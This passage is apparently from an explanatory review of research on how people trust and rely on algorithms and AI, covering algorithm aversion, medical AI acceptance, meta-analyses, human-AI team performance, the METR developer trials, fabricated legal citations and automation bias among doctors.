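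People's average errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in this task, and nearly twice as large in another task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it. Seeing the model lose does not explain this, because 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of predictions had watched the model do better. Among those who had watched it do better, the effect was still clear in three of the four studies, and in the other it was too weak to rule out chance.

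This pattern is called algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm is more accurate. It seems to arise because people forgive human mistakes more easily than an algorithm's. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people with no practice, but 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's predictions. People who had seen only their own mistakes rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, compared with 2.70 for those with no practice, a difference that could be due to chance.

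Some of the loss of confidence was justified. In the largest study, which had 1,036 participants, people with no practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. People who had watched it expected about 15, and the true figure was 6. Their expectations were more accurate, but their choices were worse, because which choice paid more depended on whether the model predicted better than they did. On average, even people who had seen both sets of predictions thought the model's errors were smaller than their own.

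### Advice with an algorithm's name on it

In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below the actual weight) and let them revise their guesses. Half read that the figure came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

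People gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Two more experiments had the same result. The table shows the average weight of advice, where 1 means that people adopted the advice completely.

| Task | Participants | Weight given to an "algorithm" | Weight given to "other people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
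| Predicting whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to advice from humans than from algorithms.

People who show "algorithm appreciation", a preference for advice from algorithms over advice from people, can still rely on algorithms too little. In one experiment, 671 people got advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about halfway toward the single person's estimate and all the way toward the algorithm's. They moved 24 percent of the way toward the person's estimate and 34 percent toward the algorithm's, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further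 short of how much they should have relied on it.

### Why both results can hold

Participants in the 2019 experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. As Logg and colleagues point out, the 2015 participants who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split. Together, the two papers suggest that many people start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail.

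People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Using the airline task from 2015, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the model and another participant, 88 percent chose the model, compared with 66 percent of those choosing between the model and themselves. Both groups were equally confident in the model, but people were more confident in themselves than in another participant. People can therefore prefer their own estimate because they trust themselves, even if they don't distrust the algorithm.

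Expertise seems to have a similar effect. The same team gave four estimation tasks to 301 people recruited online and 70 professionals in American national security, many of whom made forecasts at work. One question was whether the United Kingdom would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, when the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'.

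That accuracy gap rests on only three forecasts, and in one of them the advice was a 12 percent chance of something that then happened. The two groups also differed in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men. The finding that professionals took little advice from anyone is better supported. It suggests that a doctor or engineer who ignores an AI tool may have nothing against AI in particular and may ignore advice from colleagues too.

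### Tasks that seem to need feeling

People trust algorithms more with some tasks than with others. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, describe six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. They distinguish objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, from subjective ones, which seem to depend on opinion or intuition. People considered algorithms better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

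Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports an experiment with real Facebook advertisements. For dating advice, 2.1 percent of people clicked when the adviser was human and 0.5 percent when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8 and 1.6 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clicks are real behaviour, but they may show curiosity more than trust. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees each advertisement, so the groups may not have been fully comparable.

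The dating result may differ from that of the attraction experiment, in which people gave an algorithm more weight, because the tasks were different. Participants in the attraction experiment estimated a stranger's taste on a scale from 1 to 100, and the alternative to the algorithm was a group of other strangers, so the task could look like a measurement problem. Someone who clicks on an advertisement for dating advice wants help with their own love life and may see the subject as a personal matter.

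Changing how people see a task can also change how much they rely on an algorithm. Castelo and colleagues asked participants to predict a stock index with an algorithm's help. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 when the researchers described stock prices as driven by numerical indicators, but 0.22 when they described prices as driven by feelings and intuition. It recovered to 0.36 if participants had first read that algorithms could make art and music and understand emotions. None of this changed the algorithm's accuracy, so the same techniques could also raise trust in a bad algorithm.

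### Patients who see themselves as exceptions

In medicine, people may object to AI because they think it will treat them as a standard case. NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers* summarises a 2019 paper in which Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge call this worry "uniqueness neglect". Their participants were less willing to accept care from an AI provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as tailored to the patient, when a doctor stayed in charge of the decision, or when the patient was somebody else.

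Researchers disagreed about how strong the resistance is. In three of the experiments, people compared a human provider with an AI provider for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or heart surgery, using a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that whenever the AI had the better record, the average answer favoured it, ranging from 4.64 to 5.97. People preferred the human only in some of the comparisons where the two were equally good.

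In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied that they had never claimed that people always reject AI. They argued that a large enough advantage in accuracy or price can outweigh people's dislike of it. In another of their experiments, participants chose among providers that differed in accuracy, price and whether they were human. Whether the provider was human mattered most, closely followed by accuracy. But accuracy ranged only from 81 to 87 percent, and it would probably have mattered more if the range had been wider.

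The two sides largely agree about the data. People tend to prefer a doctor to an AI provider that is only as good. They tend to prefer the AI when it is clearly better, though by a smaller margin than they would prefer an equally superior human.

In a more recent study, American adults were more likely to choose medical AI in scenarios where it performed better, had official approval or worked alongside a clinician, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy outweighed every other factor, and that a clinician's presence made people 18.4 percent more likely to choose a visit that used AI. The preference for having a clinician involved fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which 81 percent wanted both a human and an AI to read their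 scans.

### Being allowed to change the answer

People are much more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) told participants a model's average error and asked them to choose between its forecasts and their own. Some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it, while others could make limited changes.

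| Task and participants | Chose the model when they could not change it | Could change every forecast a little | Could change half the forecasts by any amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Students' test scores, 816 people online | 47% | 71% (up to 10), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | Not tested |

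People were more willing to use a model when they could correct its predictions, but allowing larger corrections barely increased its appeal. It should have increased more if people wanted this control because they sometimes knew better than the model. The model for test scores was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, so changing a prediction by up to 2 percentiles could make little difference to its accuracy. Yet permission to do so raised the share of people who chose the model by about 20 percentage points, and those who got it changed the predictions by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

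Participants who could adjust the test-score model forecast more accurately than those who could not, because more of them used it. Too much freedom to adjust forecasts can undo this benefit. In the airline task, people who could change half the forecasts by any amount made large changes and did no better overall than people who could change nothing.

In these three studies, the researchers found no notable differences in how much confidence people said they had in the model. Control changed how much people relied on the model without clearly changing how much they trusted it. This may help explain why so many people use chatbots whose answers they say they don't trust, since users can edit a chatbot's draft as much as they like before anyone else sees it.

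### Pooling the experiments

By 2025 there were enough experiments for researchers to combine their results statistically in a meta-analysis. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes one by Jackson Lu and seven co-authors, which covers 163 studies and more than 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 kinds of decision. The team proposed that people prefer AI to a human only when they think that AI is more capable than people at the task and that the task doesn't require personal treatment. Detecting fraud usually meets both conditions, while therapy and job interviews do not.

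This explains much of what the separate experiments found. People think an AI is less capable after seeing it make errors. Describing dating as a matter of data makes AI seem more capable of helping with it, and may also make dating seem less personal. Uniqueness neglect is the belief that personal treatment is needed and that AI can't provide it.

The word "only" is too strong, though. Participants in the medical experiments wanted the more accurate AI to screen them for cancer, even though the team lists cancer screening among the decisions people consider personal. The two conditions are probably better treated as factors to weigh than as requirements, as Longoni and colleagues argued about medicine. The account also doesn't explain where people get their beliefs about capability, which may be wrong.

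A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, consumers responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (Cohen's d = −0.21). This aversion was close to zero in the most recent years, especially in judgements of performance and competence. It was also smaller in more realistic studies.

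That trend suggests that aversion to AI shrank during a period when American approval of it fell. Both can be true because the experimenters asked people whether they wanted AI or a human for a particular job, while pollsters asked what AI will do to society. The trend doesn't prove that people changed, since it comes from different experiments in different years, and researchers may have chosen different tasks over time.

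The meta-analyses have conflicting findings about robots. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that people were more favourable to physical robots, such as restaurant waiters, than to algorithms without a body. Zehnle and colleagues found that robots got the most negative responses. The two teams included different studies, and people may react differently to a robot waiter than to a robot in transport or public safety, where Zehnle and colleagues found more resistance. A third meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, covers 287 results from more than 119,000 people. It also lists capability among the features of AI that affect acceptance.

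### From statistical models to chatbots

The early experiments used models that produced a single number. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm was, 42 percent described mathematics, an equation or a calculation. Results about "algorithms" may therefore not apply to chatbots, which write paragraphs and can sound sympathetic.

The type of task still seems to matter. People give lower ratings to AI-written creative work, and they judge others more harshly for using AI for social tasks than for coding. Both results fit the older finding that people resist algorithms more in subjective matters.

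Resistance to medical AI seems weaker when people don't know they are reading AI advice. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people rated medical advice without knowing its source. They found the AI's answers more trustworthy, valid and satisfying than doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong. The older experiments changed the label on identical advice, whereas this one hid the label and let the advice differ. People can therefore prefer a chatbot's answers and still object to having one as their doctor. Part of the preference may come from the answers' confident tone, which doesn't indicate whether they are right.

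Trust in medical AI also depends on the result it gives. Five studies summarised in the American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* found that people were less willing to follow an AI's recommendation when the result was good news, meaning that they didn't need medical care. That could be sensible caution, because missing necessary care may harm a patient more than an unnecessary appointment would.

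Algorithm aversion after an error is the hardest of the older results to apply to chatbots. The participants in 2015 saw the right answer after every forecast. A person who asks a chatbot about a historical event or a drug usually isn't shown the right answer afterward, so many errors go unnoticed and can't reduce trust. The effect should be strongest in work like programming, where mistakes eventually show up.

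### People who know less about AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy were typically more receptive to AI. The pattern appeared in data from several countries and in six further studies. Most people the researchers surveyed about this had expected those who understand AI to be more open to it.

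The less knowledgeable people were more likely to see AI as magical, and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. Their enthusiasm did not come from thinking AI more capable, more ethical or less dangerous to humanity. The pattern changed for tasks that people don't think of as distinctively human, which is what we would expect if awe explains the enthusiasm. Someone who knows that a language model writes a poem by producing one likely word after another may still find the poem good, but is less likely to find it miraculous.

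Receptivity to AI is different from trust in it, which may be why surveys seem to contradict the finding that people with lower AI literacy are more receptive. Lai and colleagues found that Chinese respondents with higher AI literacy trusted generative AI more. ARF's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI* explains that in the studies behind that finding, receptivity means interest in having AI complete tasks, and literacy means objective knowledge. A person can be eager to try a chatbot on their wedding speech but unwilling to rely on its answer to a legal question. An expert may trust a tool for the jobs it does well without feeling any wonder at it.

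The samples may also matter, because most of the Chinese respondents were graduates and all had heard of generative AI, so few of them could have known as little as the least knowledgeable people elsewhere. Both findings are also correlations. To show that knowledge itself changes attitudes, researchers would have to teach a random half of a group how AI works and compare the two halves' attitudes.

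MIT Sloan reports that aversion to AI was stronger in countries with more education and internet use, which supports the link between knowledge and reluctance. But those countries are also richer and differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about how knowledge affects an individual.

Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from marketing to people who know less about AI, and that explaining the technology may reduce its appeal. If so, education could make people less enthusiastic about AI while making their trust more accurate. This would look like a failure in a survey that measured only enthusiasm.

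### Does using AI build trust?

A single survey can't show whether frequent users trust AI more because they use it, but surveying the same group several times could help. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52 to 96 percent.

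| Average rating, from 1 to 8 | First survey (21 people) | Second survey (36 people) | Third survey (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reliable AI is | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| How safe data is with AI | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

Perceived reliability rose while confidence in data safety fell, plausibly because users can tell from the answers whether they are helpful, but not what happens to their data. Heavy users in Annenberg's survey were also as worried about privacy as non-users.

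The numbers are too small to be strong evidence, and the researchers ran no significance tests. By a rough calculation that treats the three surveys as separate samples, chance alone would produce a change as large as the one in reliability about one time in 20, and a change as large as the one in data safety about one time in 10. People also joined and left between surveys, and the share of students grew from 43 to 61 percent. The AI tools themselves may have changed over the six months, and the study had no comparison group that avoided them.

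The University Network's *Most Patients Trust Doctors Over AI, but Welcome Cancer-Detecting Tech* describes two national surveys in which Americans trusted doctors far more than AI for health decisions. Brief exposure to a tool that helps detect early signs of cervical cancer appeared to increase trust and excitement. However, participants only saw an example of one promising use, which is very different from spending months using a tool that sometimes fails.

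In their 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to watch a model at work, which strengthens the evidence on how experience affects trust. Watching the model reduced trust in it, even though it outperformed the people it was compared with, probably because participants had expected far too much of it. If trust depends on how a tool performs relative to expectations, people who expected little will trust it more after using it, and people who expected a lot will trust it less.

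That would explain several results that otherwise conflict. In Wiley's surveys, scientists' opinion of AI's abilities fell, and many of them had probably started with high hopes. In the German study, the rating for reliability started low and rose, while the rating for data safety started high and fell, and both ended at 4.9. It would also explain why trust in AI stayed flat in Quinnipiac's polls while use grew, if pleasant surprises and disappointments roughly cancelled out. None of these studies measured each person's expectations before they started using AI, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

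### Trust after an error

The 2015 experiments show how quickly people can lose trust in an algorithm, but they show little about how to restore it. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves with the model, participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This belief may make trust harder to regain, because people who think an algorithm can't learn have reason to expect it to repeat any error they see.

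This belief was fair for the fixed formula in the experiment but is less fair for AI products that companies update every few months. Even so, a chatbot that apologises for a mistake may well make it again in the next conversation. In the two experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), the degree of aversion after an error varied.

The most useful evidence is about how to prevent the loss of trust. In a fourth study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned each of 818 people a method for making ten forecasts. Some had to accept the model's forecasts, some could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and some could use them however they liked. Participants then learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more forecasts.

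People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more willing to go on using the model. Having this control also kept them from losing confidence in the model after it made mistakes. Perhaps they felt partly responsible for the result, or assumed that their changes had prevented a worse one. In the long run, people who could make only limited adjustments did better than those with complete freedom.

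People may also trust a tool more when they are told how often it is right compared with the alternative, instead of discovering its errors one at a time. Participants in the medical experiments read summary accuracy figures for both providers and preferred the more accurate AI. Participants in the 2015 studies watched individual mistakes, and many rejected the more accurate model. The two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the presentation caused the different reactions. According to Castelo and colleagues, evidence that an algorithm performs better is less convincing when people see the task as subjective.

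### Small stakes, online samples and stated preferences

Many of these experiments measured a weak form of trust, if trust means relying on something when you have something to lose. Choosing the model over one's own forecasts was worth an average of 40 cents in the first study from 2015, and 20 cents or less in the airline studies. Someone might give up 20 cents for the fun of backing their own judgement, but follow the better forecast when their savings depended on it. However, Castelo and colleagues found that people were less willing to rely on algorithms when the consequences were serious.

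Many participants were students or people who take online studies for pay. In the largest study from 2015, the researchers turned away 217 people who failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, and another 187 left before making the main choice. Random assignment usually keeps comparisons between groups sound in such a sample, but the percentages are less reliable as estimates for the whole population. For example, 32 percent of participants in a university laboratory chose a model for test scores that they could not modify, compared with 47 percent online.

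Another problem is that many of the medical experiments asked people to imagine being patients. MIT Sloan reports that people were more favourable to AI in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour, so hypothetical questions may overstate how ready people are to use AI. But Zehnle and colleagues found less aversion in more realistic studies. Given these opposing results, real patients could be either more or less favourable to AI than the people who imagined being patients.

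## Whether people rely on AI when it is right

Some researchers give people tasks, show them AI's output and count how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong, rather than asking them what they would do. People in these studies accept many wrong answers and sometimes ignore right ones.

### What people think a chatbot knows

When a language model chooses among possible answers, it assigns each one a probability. Researchers can read these probabilities as the model's confidence, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' confidence with that of people who read what the models wrote.

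The main experiments had 301 American participants. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Two of the three question sets came from exams that were too hard for most participants, so they had to judge mainly by the explanation.

People's estimates were further from the truth than the models' own probabilities, mostly because people overestimated the models on the exam questions. Steyvers and colleagues call this the calibration gap. People were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only about 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

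In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write longer or shorter explanations and say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People were more confident in answers that sounded sure and in answers with longer explanations, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then simulated a more candid chatbot by keeping only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at recognising doubtful answers. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and a warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up. Across the exam experiments, people were right 33 percent of the time when they rejected the model's answer, while the model's answer was right in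 39 percent of those cases.

These models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time, because they are old and the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. A current chatbot would get far more of these questions right, so the same readers would be less overconfident. There is less reason to think that readers have stopped treating a long explanation as a sign of accuracy.

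### When a person makes AI's output worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on a scale much like Cohen's d, but worse, by 0.23, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

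Two tasks from one set of experiments show how much this depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task to begin with. The AI was equally accurate in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people must have changed about four more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. With the birds, they knew enough to correct many of the AI's mistakes and still benefit from its help. The pooled results also show that when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average, and when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

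Even a good reviewer can lower the accuracy of a very accurate tool. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 percent of a tool's wrong answers and only 10 percent of its right ones, then answers 60 percent of the rejected questions correctly. If the tool alone is right 95 percent of the time, the final answers will be right 93.6 percent of the time.

| Tool's right answers, out of 1,000 | Wrong answers the reviewer fixes | Right answers the reviewer spoils | Final score |
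|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 144 | 28 | 816 |
| 950 | 24 | 38 | 936 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but with the better tool has fewer errors to fix and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. A review process that works well today could therefore start to do harm when the AI improves, unless the reviewers also get better or overrule it less often.

### Newer experiments with chatbots

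Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative. The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35).

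The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. It drops to 0.20 without the outlying experiments, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure, so it is unclear whether the loss has grown. The agents may also have made mistakes, since the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested are probably well behind current ones.

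Riedl and Weidmann reached a more hopeful result in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026). They analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. Working alone, people got 55.5 percent right, GPT-4o got 71 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, got 39 percent. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, they estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

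People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o did alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they weren't just copying it. How well someone worked with AI was only partly related to how well they worked alone. People whose messages showed a better grasp of what information the AI had did better with its help, but no better when they worked alone.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw AI advice with an explanation but could not reply to it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. In a conversation, users can question a step or ask for another approach instead of only accepting or rejecting the advice. But the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain the whole difference.

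Talking with an accurate AI model did not reliably lead people to the right answer in a British study of medical advice. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults scenarios written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and whether to seek care. Working alone from the full text, three models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. A control group, most of whom used a search engine or their own knowledge, did better than the people with chatbots.

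The transcripts show two separate problems. A relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 percent of the conversations. When none came up, it was often because the user had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Even when a relevant condition did come up, many people did not include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34 percent of them were correct, so users had to choose among them without medical knowledge.

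Both users' poor judgement and inconsistent advice from the models contributed. Two people described the same kind of brain bleed to a model in very similar words. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Newer models may produce better questions and more consistent advice, but high scores on medical exam questions aren't evidence of that, because the models' scores did not predict how well people did with them.

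### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

Judging whether a tool saves time is harder than judging whether an answer is right, because nobody sees how long the same job would have taken without the tool. In early 2025 METR, an American research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial of whether AI saves programmers time. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large projects whose code is public.

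The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before starting | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
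| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. It is clearer that the programmers were mistaken, and doing the work themselves barely changed their minds. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply elsewhere, because the programmers were experts working on code they knew very well, in projects with high standards.

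That finding of a slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4 percent for the new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect, but METR thinks they understate the benefit because the people who expected the most from AI didn't take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

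METR thinks AI was probably speeding these programmers up more by early 2026, but it has no reliable estimate of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Programmers' forecasts may therefore be useful for choosing tasks, even if their average forecast is wrong.

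Gains may be larger inside AI companies. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He infers that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them still need checking. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it tempting to take on quick jobs that matter less. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both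 had overstated the gain.

A programmer can also be right that AI saves them time, even if their colleagues lose time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that analyses software teams. Individual output rose, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer rose several times faster. The evidence on quality is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that had ordered its 802 developers to double their output with AI. It found that output doubled and the share of changes later undone did not rise.

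### Invented cases in court

An invented court citation is one of the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone can look up the case. In 2023 a New York judge penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, contained 1,455 court decisions about such material by May 2026. By 10 October it contained 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill.

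Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). They often use AI because they can't get a lawyer, and many may not know that it can invent a case.

The list leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that somebody corrected before a judge wrote about them. It also can't show how often people who use AI make this mistake, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. With more users, the count could rise even if each user became more careful. Judges and opposing lawyers are probably also looking harder for fakes.

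Specialist tools that search real legal sources before answering also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found these errors at rates of 17 to 33 percent, though the tools may have improved since.

Many programmers say they trust AI's output when they can easily verify it. But the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* didn't verify the output they used, even though they could easily have done so.

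### Doctors who follow wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that researchers in Pakistan ran with 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

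About 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the doctors with flawed advice were also 18 percentage points less likely to put the right diagnosis first. That figure is an average over all six cases, including three in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 37 percentage points.

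The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. An AI that is wrong in half of all cases is also far less accurate than most doctors would tolerate for long. But the doctors had other resources and were free to ignore ChatGPT, so time pressure or misplaced confidence probably led some of them to follow its flawed advice.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

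| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other studies show doctors and medical students using AI well. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a 2026 trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5 percent of responses from the model AMIE. They caught most of these details, and the cardiologists with AI made fewer errors overall. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone.

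The cardiologists caught most errors, probably because they could check the model's claims against the patient's test results. They could notice, for example, when the model described something that a scan report did not mention. These two trials used errors that the models happened to make, while the Pakistani researchers and Dratsch's team planted theirs. Planted errors show what happens when advice is wrong, but estimating the total harm also requires knowing how often advice is wrong in practice.

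### Search summaries that change people's views

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether the AI summaries above search results influence opinion. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, they showed 2,004 participants mock results pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none.

People's attitudes moved toward the position of the summary they saw, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes slightly more than one in the middle. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, while the effect of summaries that stressed benefits on these outcomes was too small to distinguish from chance.

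The two kinds of summary pushed people in opposite directions on the same topics, so people's views depended partly on which side of the evidence they were shown. There were no right answers, so this is not over-reliance in the strict sense, and changing your mind after reading new information can be sensible. An effect of a quarter of a standard deviation is small for one person, but it could matter more across the billions of people who see such summaries, if it lasts and if real summaries are as one-sided as those in the experiment.

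### Does stated trust predict reliance?

Xu and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted AI in general. In most comparisons, people with more trust moved further toward the summary, though trust made no difference to how much the harm summaries changed their attitudes. This is some of the best evidence that people's stated trust is related to what they do.

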